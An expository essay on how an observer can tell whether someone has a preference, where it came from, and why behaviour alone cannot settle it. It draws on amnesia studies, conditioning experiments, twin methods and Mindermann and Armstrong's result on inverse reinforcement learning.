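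Suppose a customer has ordered tea on 26 visits and coffee on 14. A single ranking with tea on top leaves the 14 coffee orders unexplained, and adding a second with coffee on top explains them. If the waiter thinks she makes a mistake on at most one visit in ten, his threshold is 4 unexplained orders out of 40, so he should infer two preferences. If he thinks she could be mistaken on up to four visits in ten, the threshold is 16 and he should infer one.

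Liang applies the method to milk purchases by 500 Danish households, using approximate counts from an earlier study.

| Number of rankings | Purchases left unexplained | Explained by the last ranking added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

An observer who expects mistakes in 5 per cent of purchases would accept a ranking only if it explained more than 25 purchases, and so would stop at three rankings. The fifth ranking probably describes only noise. But each household contributed only one observation, so the three rankings may belong to different households. The example illustrates the method but doesn't show that any one shopper has several preferences.

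Liang proves that with enough observations the method will almost certainly find the right number of preferences, provided that mistakes are rare and the preferences are few and lead to sufficiently different choices. But the observer may still be unable to tell what those preferences are. Without a record of the context of each choice, no set of three or more rankings can be recovered exactly, because some other set of the same size or smaller always explains the same choices. Two rankings can be recovered only if the best option in each is the worst in the other. An observer who records the context of each choice, such as the weather and the company, may therefore learn more than one who only counts the choices.

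### When moral choices shift

Even with a record of when people made each choice, it is hard to tell a changed preference from a noisy one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that came up twice in every session.

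On average, people gave a different answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the pair involved more trade-offs, when they seemed to take more features into account, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not just random noise. But people with one fixed preference would also make more mistakes on closely matched patients, as the logit rule predicts, so greater inconsistency on harder pairs doesn't show that anyone's preference changed.

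The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to the eight features in each session, and checked whether the estimates for different sessions predicted the same choices. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| | Steadier estimated weights | Less steady estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
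| Steadier answers to repeated pairs | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers to repeated pairs | 55 people | 153 people |

Splitting people at the median puts about half of them in the less steady group however steady people are overall, so the table doesn't show how common real instability is. The 153 people who were less steady on both measures may have changed their minds, but erratic answers would also make their estimated weights vary, even if their real priorities stayed the same.

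The 49 people with steady answers but shifting weights, like the 147 steadiest people, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or may have worked out what they thought and no longer needed the other features. Someone designing a system to allocate kidneys would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices could be the same in both.

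Tiredness within a session seems unlikely to have caused a trend that continued across sessions on different days, though people may have become bored with the task. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That might help, but asking for reasons can change what people choose, as it did for the students who had to explain their taste in posters.

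## Where a preference comes from, and how its source can be found from outside

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, but people can't report an episode they have forgotten or never noticed. Somebody else has to find the source of the preference, which is easiest for a researcher who created that source and so already knows it. In a 1911 report, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described creating such a source by hiding a pin in his palm and shaking hands with a patient who had amnesia. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, recount that the patient refused to shake his hand the next day but had no memory of the pin.

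### Boswell and the three strangers

In their 1993 study of Boswell, whose brain damage had left him unable to learn new facts or faces, Tranel and Damasio tested the effects of kindness as well as unpleasantness. Boswell's illness and injuries resemble patient B's so closely that the two are very probably the same man.

Over a week, Boswell met three people who were playing parts. *Subliminal social motivation* summarises Damasio's account of a patient called David, who appears to be Boswell. It describes the good character as warm and cheerful. The bad character was cold and abrupt and made him sit through boring tests, and the third was neutral. The researchers then showed him sets of photographs that included one of the three people and a stranger, and asked which person he would like best.

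Boswell chose the good character nearly 80 per cent of the time and almost never chose the bad one. Each set contained at least two faces, so by guessing he would have picked the good character at most half the time. Yet he remembered none of the three, even when the researchers gave him cues.

The bad character was played by a pleasant young woman whom he would ordinarily have liked, so her looks probably didn't put him off. He could still have preferred the good character simply because that person had a kind face.

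*Affective Learning and Psychophysiological Reactivity in Dementia Patients* (Blessing, Keil and colleagues, 2012) measured how people's reactions to the same faces changed. People with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers rated neutral male faces, which the researchers then paired with invented biographies. Both groups' ratings then shifted to match the biographies. In a later session, the patients could neither recall the biographies nor recognise the faces, whereas the volunteers could do both.

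Boswell could say whom he liked best, so he knew he had a preference, but he didn't know its source. His case also shows that a preference's source can differ from its basis. Someone who says she likes a colleague because he is kind is usually naming both. Boswell didn't know that the man in the photograph had been kind to him, so kindness could only be the source, and his preference must have been based on something in the face. If the man had had a rude identical twin, Boswell would presumably have chosen the twin just as often.

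Tranel and Damasio argue that only a patient like Boswell can demonstrate this kind of learning, because other people may remember facts about a person and choose accordingly. But experiments on patients with less severe amnesia have produced similar results. Reed College's *Emotions, Memory, and Voting* describes amnesic patients who chose the political candidate closer to their own views, although they couldn't remember the candidates' positions. The researchers speculate that the patients had sorted the candidates into "similar to me" and "not similar to me", and kept the resulting feeling after forgetting the facts.

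### Learning that healthy people don't notice

People with normal memories can also acquire preferences without noticing how. In *preference conditioning*, something neutral becomes attractive because it is repeatedly paired with something pleasant. Ingrid Johnsrude and her colleagues (2000) showed people abstract patterns, some paired with food more often than others, while they were busy with another task. Afterwards, people tended to prefer the patterns paired with food most often. Most hadn't noticed the connection, and they explained their preferences by how the patterns looked.

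Johnsrude and colleagues also tested patients who had lost the front part of one temporal lobe, including the amygdala, in surgery. These patients did not acquire the preference, but patients who had surgery on a frontal lobe did. Boswell, however, had lost his amygdala on both sides and still learned whom to like, so Tranel and Damasio concluded that such learning doesn't require the amygdala. The results may differ because a week of good treatment can produce a preference by a route that food and patterns can't, or because the surgery removed tissue around the amygdala that the learning depends on.

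Pairing may not be necessary. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like things merely by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the *mere-exposure effect*. In 1980 Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed 24 people ten irregular octagons, five times each, for a thousandth of a second each time. They then showed each octagon beside a new one. People said they liked the old octagon better 60 per cent of the time, but picked it as the one they had seen only 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

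That doesn't prove they recognised nothing. If the 240 judgements of each kind were independent, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true rate of recognition could have been as high as 54 per cent. People may also use their memories differently depending on the question. Someone asked which octagon she saw may search for a remembered detail, find none and guess, whereas someone asked which one she likes may just follow a faint sense of familiarity.

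Newell and Shanks doubt most claims of unconscious influence, so they set demanding standards for tests of awareness. They say researchers should ask about awareness immediately, ask about the information that actually affects the choice, and make the question sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. The standards are sensible, but they make it hard to establish that someone was unaware, since a critic can always propose a more sensitive question.

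### Feeling which cards are good

Researchers have had the same dispute about the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study how people learn from wins and losses. Players choose cards from four decks. The bad decks pay more immediately than the good decks but lose more in the long run. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the good decks.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, a 1997 study by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, found that healthy players of a card game began choosing from the better decks before they realised which strategy worked best. They also began to sweat slightly when about to make a risky choice, before they knew it was risky. Some patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

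But Bechara and colleagues had asked only two broad questions, about what players knew of the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland later used a more detailed questionnaire. Turnbull and colleagues report that after 20 cards players could say something about how good or bad the decks were, and that after 50 most could identify the good ones. Another study, in which players rated each deck, also found that they knew something about the decks after the first 20 cards.

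These results count against the claim that the players had a preference they didn't know about, but they don't show whether the players knew its source. A player can dislike a deck, and say so, without knowing that her dislike comes from two large losses a few minutes earlier. Turnbull and colleagues describe this early knowledge as a gut feeling rather than an understanding of the game.

### When amnesic patients play the game

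Studies of people with amnesia can test whether players need to remember their wins and losses, but the results conflict. In 2006 Turnbull and Evans reported on SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke, who played the game once a week for three weeks. He did at least as well as healthy players every week, although he couldn't recall anything about earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Turnbull (2018), in *Remembering and feeling*, describes SL as polite but unsure at first who the examiner was and what he wanted. In later sessions SL greeted him warmly and asked far fewer questions.

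SL's warmth is better evidence of a lasting preference than his card playing. The researchers changed the pattern of rewards between sessions, so what he felt about a deck the previous week would have been an unreliable guide. He must have done much of his learning within each session.

In the same year, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 11 amnesic patients. Two came to prefer some decks over others, but the other nine chose at random. The researchers made players wait ten seconds between cards so they could measure sweating, whereas SL had played without a wait. The wait might have been long enough for the patients to lose track of what had happened.

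Gupta and Duff (2009) tested this explanation in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*. Five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain played once with a six-second wait and once without. Healthy players learned in both versions, but the patients learned in neither, so the delay is unlikely to explain the conflict.

Only three of these 17 patients developed a preference. That isn't a fair estimate of how often amnesic people can learn the game, because researchers are more likely to publish a single case like SL's if the patient does something surprising. The failures show that most people with such damage can't learn the game, but even one success shows that a person can learn it without being able to recall playing it, unless that patient's memory was better than the tests suggested.

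*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2018 review, notes that patients with prefrontal damage tended to prefer the risky decks, while patients with hippocampal damage preferred no deck. The hippocampal patients apparently acquired no preference from their experience of the game, rather than a bad one.

Boswell's task was easier because each person he met was either always kind or always unkind, so every meeting with that person could add to the same feeling. In the card game, the worst decks also give the largest immediate rewards. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (2014) argues that players have to combine varied wins and losses into an overall judgement and disregard outcomes that don't fit it, which makes heavier demands on the hippocampus. That would explain most of the failures, though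 not SL's success. The conflict is therefore mostly about how complicated a forgotten experience can be and still leave a preference behind.

### Tracing a dislike of cloves

These researchers all knew what their participants had experienced. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees the preference first and has to work backwards to its source. For example, a man can't bear cloves and has forgotten that his childhood dentist's surgery reeked of clove oil. His sister remembers the dentist and suspects that the visits caused the dislike. She could be wrong, because many other children visited that dentist and some presumably like cloves.

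*A controlled history* could show that her explanation is possible. Researchers would decide who experiences a smell alongside something pleasant or unpleasant, then compare the results. *Olfactory preference conditioning changes the reward value of reinforced and non-reinforced odors* did this with rats and two smells: eugenol, the main smell of cloves, and geraniol, which smells of roses. The rats had no significant preference at first. Eight then got sugar water with eugenol and plain water with geraniol, and another eight got the reverse. Each group later preferred the smell it had received with sugar, even when both smells came with plain water. An inborn liking for one of the smells can't explain opposite preferences in the two groups.

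But showing that an experience *can* cause a preference does not show that it caused this one. In Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's experiment, people preferred the old octagon 60 per cent of the time. They would have done so about half the time if the earlier flashes had had no effect. If the flashes made nobody like an old octagon less, they account for 10 of every 60 choices of an old octagon, or one in six. Nobody can tell which choices those were, even though the researchers controlled everything the participants saw, and the man's sister has much less information than the researchers had.

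*Brain lesions* show which parts of the brain a preference needs, rather than where it came from. Even a complete account of the clove-hater's brain might not reveal the dentist's role in the dislike. A patient's failure to acquire a preference is harder to interpret than a success like Boswell's, because the damage may have affected attention, perception or the ability to express a preference instead of learning. The patients in Johnsrude's experiment had their surgery before they saw the patterns, so their results don't show whether the same surgery would have removed an existing preference.

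*Twin comparison* can help separate inherited from acquired differences. If the man has an identical twin who went to another dentist and loves cloves, their genes alone can't explain the dislike. If the twin hates cloves too, the cause could be their genes or something else they shared, such as their mother's heavily spiced cakes.

Researchers compare many pairs of twins to estimate how much each kind of cause contributes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let *h* be the share of the differences in a preference that comes from genes, and *c* the share that comes from surroundings that twins have in common. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

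r<sub>identical</sub> = h + c

r<sub>fraternal</sub> = h/2 + c

Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives

h = 2(r<sub>identical</sub> − r<sub>fraternal</sub>)

Suppose the correlation for liking cloves is 0.50 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins. Then h is 0.30, c is 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error. The effect of the dentist visit would belong in that last part if only one twin had gone.

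The calculation assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in any way that affects the preference. If parents served identical twins the same meals but let fraternal twins choose, h would be too large. The result describes differences across a population, so it doesn't mean that 30 per cent of one man's dislike is inherited. Like reliability, h would not reflect an inborn liking for sugar that everyone shared equally.

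*Intervention on the suspected cause* is the only one of these methods the man could easily try by himself. He could drink good mulled wine every winter and see whether his dislike faded. If it did, he would know that experience can change the dislike, but not that experience created it, because people also learn to like things they disliked from birth, such as bitter drinks.

Intervention works better for a cause that is still operating. When Nguyen and Berridge switched off the laser, their rats touched the electrified rod much less, which is good evidence that the laser was sustaining the attraction. But what sustains a preference may differ from what started it. A woman may start drinking her coffee black because her office has no milk, and still drink it black ten years later in an office with plenty. Offering her milk now would not change how she drinks it, even though her preference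 began with the lack of milk.

The sister would therefore do best to combine evidence. School friends who had the same dentist might dislike cloves more often than other people their age. An old letter might show that her brother enjoyed clove biscuits before his first appointment, and this would be especially useful because it would make an inborn dislike unlikely. Neither piece of evidence would rule out another bad experience at about the same time.

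### Whether one must know the source to know the preference

Since sources are so hard to trace, it would be bad news if nobody could know a preference without knowing its source. There is a serious argument for that conclusion:

1. Knowing a preference means knowing what the person would choose in new circumstances, not only what she has chosen so far.
2. What she would choose in new circumstances depends on what produced the preference.
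3. So anyone who doesn't know the source doesn't know the preference.

Suppose Nadia and Ruth each choose clove tea over mint tea in 19 of 20 trials. Ruth was born with a liking for cloves, which Simonson would call an inherent preference. Nadia acquired her liking last week, when an experimenter repeatedly paired the smell of cloves with sugar while she was busy with something else. Neither woman knows where her preference came from.

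A café owner can establish that both women have a preference, because luck is as poor an explanation for their choices as it was for Patient B's. He can look for the basis of the preference by varying the cups, the colour of the tea and the order in which he serves it. He doesn't need to know anything about experiments or genes for either task. The argument goes wrong at the third step, because someone can know what a person would choose in many new circumstances but not in all of them.

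The second step is partly right, however, as the owner discovers when he considers buying a year's supply of clove tea. Suppose he thinks that an inborn preference has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year and a conditioned one only a 30 per cent chance, and that each woman is equally likely to have either kind. His forecast for each is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Another hundred choices this week would leave the forecast at 60 per cent, because both sources lead to the same choices. If he learned about the experiment, the forecast for Nadia would fall to 30 per cent.

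His forecast is reliable only if conditioned preferences fade, as he assumes. When the researchers tested the rats again a month later, the rats still preferred the smell that had come with sugar. But a month between tests differs from a month of drinking unsweetened clove tea, during which Nadia could learn that the smell no longer comes with sugar. Knowing the source helps the owner only if he also knows how preferences from that source usually change over time.

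He has a similar problem predicting whether the women will like clove biscuits. Ruth may like cloves in anything, while Nadia may like only the particular smell the experimenter used. Here he can offer both women a biscuit. He would learn more about the basis of their preferences from their reactions, and could then predict their response to clove cake without knowing how either preference began.

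It is harder to test in advance whether a preference will survive reflection. If Nadia hears about the experiment, she may feel tricked and switch to mint, or she may not mind and keep drinking the same tea. Ruth has less reason to feel tricked, since her preference comes from her genes. Learning the source would matter more to the hiring manager who favours men without knowing it, because his preference involves a judgement that could be wrong, unlike Nadia's taste in tea. If he discovered that he trusts male candidates because all his own bosses were men, he would have a reason to doubt his judgement of them.

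Nadia and Ruth would choose differently after a month of unsweetened tea, and the owner could discover this difference too without learning its cause. He could serve both women unsweetened clove tea every day for a month and then offer them the choice again. On Guala's view that preferences are dispositions, it is reasonable to count this as a difference in the preferences they already have, but doing so doesn't rescue the argument, because the owner can find it this way.

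## Why behaviour alone does not settle what is preferred

When Nadia and Ruth took clove tea over mint, the café owner assumed that they were choosing the tea they wanted. The waiter assumed the same of the diner at the corner table, though he allowed for occasional slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that nobody can establish this assumption just by watching what people do.

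### One behaviour, three explanations

Ruth's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she turns those wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong describe her wants with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. They call her rule for turning wants into actions a *planner*, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. The owner sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

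Suppose Ruth takes clove tea over mint every time. At least three explanations fit:

| Ruth's choice rule | Reward for clove | Reward for mint | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tea with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Clove |
| Take the tea with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Clove |
| Take clove, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Clove |

Suppose Ruth always chooses clove tea over another drink. She could like clove tea more and choose what she likes. She could also like it less but be perfectly anti-rational, so that she always picks the option she likes less. Or she could follow a fixed rule and want nothing. Her choices would be the same in all three cases, so they can't show which drink she prefers, or whether she has a preference at all.

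The fixed rule does not depend on the rewards, so we can replace the two zeros in the last row with any numbers. Ruth could love mint tea and still take clove every time. Any behaviour can be paired with any reward function in the same way. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem, whose proof they rightly call trivial.

The theorem matters to anyone who wants to act on Ruth's behalf. Suppose one tea is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the owner doesn't know which is which. If he always serves clove, she may be 2 worse off on every cup than if he had served the other tea. If he tosses a coin, she is 1 worse off on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a more general theorem, which says that however someone acts without knowing the rewards, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

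### Why more situations do not help

The waiter told apart the diner's preferences for quiet, light and the wall by watching the diner at other tables. More generally, observing someone in new situations can distinguish preferences that can't be told apart in a single situation, if the observer knows how that person's preferences lead to choices.

A man walks to a café every morning and drinks a coffee. He may go for the coffee, or he may enjoy the walk and drink the coffee only because he hates to leave a café without having had anything. In both cases, staying at home is worth 0 to him.

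| | Wants the coffee | Enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | −1 | 4 |
| Drinking a coffee | 5 | 0 |
| Leaving without one | 0 | −5 |
| Total for the walk and a coffee | 4 | 4 |
| Total for the walk and no coffee | −1 | −1 |

The totals are the same in both columns, so a man who always goes for the highest total will behave identically. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity is general. Even when the observer knows the choice rule, behaviour does not change if we shift reward between one step and the next according to

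new reward = old reward + β × (average *h* of the situation that follows) − *h* of the present situation

Here *h* is a number we choose freely for each situation, and β is the weight the agent gives to the next step. In the table, *h* is 5 inside the café and 0 elsewhere, and β is 1.

Now suppose road works divert the path so that it leads the man back to his own door. If he wanted the coffee, he will stay at home, but if he enjoyed the walk, he will go anyway. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover all the rewards, apart from a constant added to each.

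That proof depends on knowing the choice rule. A third man would behave exactly like the coffee lover if he mildly enjoyed the walk (1), hated coffee (−5) and always chose the option with the *lowest* total. On an ordinary morning he would walk to the café and drink a coffee, because −4 is lower than 0. During the road works he would stay at home, because the walk alone would total 1, which is higher than 0.

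A man who wants the opposite of what a rational man wants, but always chooses what he wants least, behaves exactly like the rational man, so no further test could tell them apart. Further tests also can't rule out that he is following a fixed rule, because we can add each new observation to the rule. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe.

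### Why simplicity does not help enough

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. A liking for clove tea certainly sounds simpler than a dislike combined with a perfect talent for failure. Mindermann and Armstrong test this impression by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They argue as follows:

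1. Anyone who has a reward function and a choice rule can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. A program for the pair is therefore, with a short addition, also a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a pair in which the agent follows it as a fixed rule and wants nothing. A few others produce a pair in which she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest reward.
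3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. The true pair also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how bad they are, so it is probably more complex.

The two simple pairs are useless as accounts of a person, because in one she has no wants and in the other she never makes a mistake. Someone who looked only for the simplest pair might still choose one of them.

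The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions in the second step are short. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but the assumption is modest, since ordinary programming languages can express these conversions briefly.

The fourth step is much less secure, and they present it as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's mistakes would have to state, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine the answer.

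But the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. A comment on the blog post *Learning human preferences* gives the example of an ice hockey match in which the teams change ends after the first period. If we have described each player by the direction he skates in, we have to rewrite everything, but if we have said which goal his team wants to score in, we need only add that the goals have changed places. Wants may shorten the description of a whole life in the same way. If so, the fixed rule would be slightly longer than the true pair, because the rule would have to contain the pair.

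This objection weakens the case for the two useless pairs but does not rule out the anti-rational pair. Turning every like in the true pair into a dislike and reversing the choice rule adds very little to the program. For Ruth it need not add anything, since "take the lower" is as short as "take the higher". Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that she likes clove tea rather than dislikes it.

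Other measures of simplicity do no better. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers measuring simplicity by how long a program takes to run, but the fixed rule runs as fast as the behaviour it copies. Another suggestion is to require the reward function and the choice rule to be about equally complex. We could get round that requirement by describing Ruth as following a fixed rule in some situations and wanting exactly what she does in the others.

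### Alice calls Bob's bet

Few people would suspect Ruth of getting everything backwards, so Mindermann and Armstrong also give a more realistic case. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Each of them makes the best hand they can from two private cards and five shared ones, which are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money already on the table, but she calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

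Alice may want to win, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. Her cards beat 989 of the 990 pairs Bob could be holding. She will expect to win if she goes by the cards, but Bob's manner may lead her to expect to lose.

| | Wants the money | Wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the cards and expects to win | Call | Fold |
| Goes by Bob's manner and expects to lose | Fold | Call |

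Her call rules out two of the four combinations, but either motive is still possible. The two Alices who call are both acting sensibly on what they believe, like the two men who went to the same pizzeria for different reasons.

More evidence would help. If Alice glimpsed Bob's two tens and folded, most people would conclude that she wanted the money. But she might have been playing seriously in the early rounds so that Bob's final victory would feel earned. Her own answer might be unreliable, because poker players bluff and people hide their attractions, though a patient friend could probably find out what she wanted.

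The friend would have to assume, however, that Alice acts to get what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a *normative assumption*. It favours one of two explanations that predict the same behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot establish it. Anyone who infers a preference from choices makes such assumptions, which need support from something other than behaviour.

### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

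One approach is to describe people's mistakes in detail and allow for them. A man who smokes every day while wishing he could stop keeps making the same mistake, so an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that he wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation.

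The model represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a chooser divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay in days and *k* is her impatience. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = $55 to her, so she takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A *naive* chooser doesn't foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

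Evans and his colleagues illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated planners with two people walking to lunch, who both prefer the vegetarian café. The naive one takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. They use a model to infer which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise would make a given route likely.

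In one experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one took the long route to the vegetarian café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the vegetarian café, and 27 of the 50 people (54 per cent) agreed. This shows that many of them did more than count the lunches, which would have favoured donuts. The majority is too small to show that most people would choose the café as the walker's preference.

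People also used what they knew about the walker. In another experiment, 120 people learned that he knew the town and had chosen the vegetarian café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the donut, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. People without this information more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or a different preference.

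The inference assumes that the walker's mistakes are of the kinds in the model, and that he really prefers whatever he would choose if delay made no difference. The second assumption could be disputed, since the walker may like donuts best and set out for the vegetarian café only because he thinks he ought to. The experiments can't settle this, because Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard. The results show that the model's inferences are much like people's, but not that either are correct, and the researchers themselves want a better standard.

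Even a correct description of someone's mistakes may not be enough to settle what they prefer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a man who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. The first column below uses the paper's numbers. The second gives different wants that lead to the same behaviour in a naive man whose impatience is 1.

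| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising, one step later | −16 | −16 |
| Enjoying the benefits, two steps later | 30 | 10 |
| Value of the whole plan when he buys | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 1 − 8 + 3.3 = −3.7 |
| Value of exercising, once he is at the gym | −16 + 15 = −1 | −16 + 5 = −11 |
| Total if delay made no difference | 13 | −5 |

Two men each buy a gym membership and go home without exercising. The first intended to exercise but found it too unpleasant. The second never intended to exercise, because he values buying the membership and going home. A friend who wanted to help would take the first man back to the gym and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments of the kind they study, the behaviour of someone who discounts hyperbolically does not reveal enough about his wants to determine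 what would be best for him without that bias.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even a very mild error in the assumed choice rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

Researchers can find independent support for a choice rule by watching people whose goals they already know. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards from behaviour without a theory of mistakes. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test with flawed behaviour. The method works only if later behaviour is of the same kind as the examples, and somebody must already know the rewards in those examples.

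Sometimes it is easy to tell what a person wants. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game, and used this to infer his beliefs about where to serve. The assumption would be wrong for a player who had taken a bribe to lose, just as it is wrong for Alice if she wants Bob to win. But it is far safer than a guess about what he likes for lunch. If he makes the same kinds of mistakes on court and elsewhere, we could then learn something about his other mistakes from the ones he makes in tennis.

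### Reading others as we read ourselves

People routinely judge what others want without using these methods, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. One is presumably that other people's minds work much like their own. If I would slam a door only when angry, I assume you are angry when you slam one.

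Agreement alone is weak support for this assumption. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment with the job applicant, readers and outsiders agreed closely about what had influenced the readers, even where both were wrong. People also agree less than they think. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

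Successfully predicting people's behaviour does not show that they choose what they prefer. If Ruth always orders clove tea, a café owner can predict her orders perfectly by assuming either that she loves it and chooses what she likes or that she hates it and chooses what she dislikes. People's survival does not prove this either, since someone who hated food and always did the opposite of what she wanted would also eat enough to survive.

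Introspection gives better support, and the theorem does not limit it because it is not behaviour. A woman who reaches for a cup can often feel that it attracts her. She may be wrong about what attracts her and not know how the attraction began, but she can still notice that she is moving towards something she wants. Patient B probably had a similar feeling about his two beakers. The woman can then infer that Ruth also moves towards what she wants, since Ruth has the same sort of body and brain and it would be strange if she alone did the opposite.

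This inference generalises from one case to many, and it gets weaker as people differ more. It gives much stronger support to the claim that Ruth generally pursues what she wants than to any claim about how much temptation or habit affects her.

### Looking inside

If behaviour does not settle what an agent prefers, an observer might look at how she reaches her decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *less* than half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who could read the programs would know which Alice wants the money.

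This works because the programs come with labels, such as "chance of winning". A brain has no labels, so someone has to decide what each part is for. The post *Learning human preferences* points out that knowing exactly how the parts connect is not enough to decide this. If two parts both take in information and feed into the choice, we could call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences".

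The post therefore proposes *structural assumptions* about what a preference is like. One is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information comes in. That is often true, but one bad oyster can end a lifelong taste for oysters overnight, and a belief in a lucky number may last for decades. The hope is that enough such assumptions will together leave only one sensible way to label the parts.

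Experiments can support some of the labels, since researchers can interfere with part of the brain and see what changes. Nguyen and Berridge used a laser to identify something that drove their rats towards the electrified rod, but the experiment did not show whether the rats preferred the rod or were merely drawn to it.

A comment on the post suggests that "preferences" may just be a way for onlookers to interpret an agent, without matching anything inside it. Guala's hiring committee is an example, because none of its members held its circular ranking. Even then, looking inside an agent could rule out some explanations of its behaviour. For example, if we found that Ruth's brain compared the two teas afresh each morning, we could rule out that she was following a fixed rule.

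### Regret as evidence

People often say they regret how something turned out, and listeners usually take this as a sign of what they wanted. *Normative assumptions: regret*, another blog post, examines what such statements add to the evidence from behaviour. In its example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone.

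He seems to prefer the sword, but his words are also behaviour. He might not care which he gets, and just like saying "I'm happy" when holding a sword and "I'm unhappy" when holding a phone. To rule this out, we have to assume that expressions of regret are true.

Even that assumption leaves open the strange possibility that he prefers the sword, wants to lie about it, and is so bad at getting what he wants that he tells the truth by mistake. If he also goes to some trouble to get the sword, we would have to suppose that he is competent at getting swords but hopeless at lying. This explanation is more complicated, and it becomes less believable as the same thing happens with other gifts. Once we have assumed that regret is honest, we can begin to use simplicity to choose between explanations.

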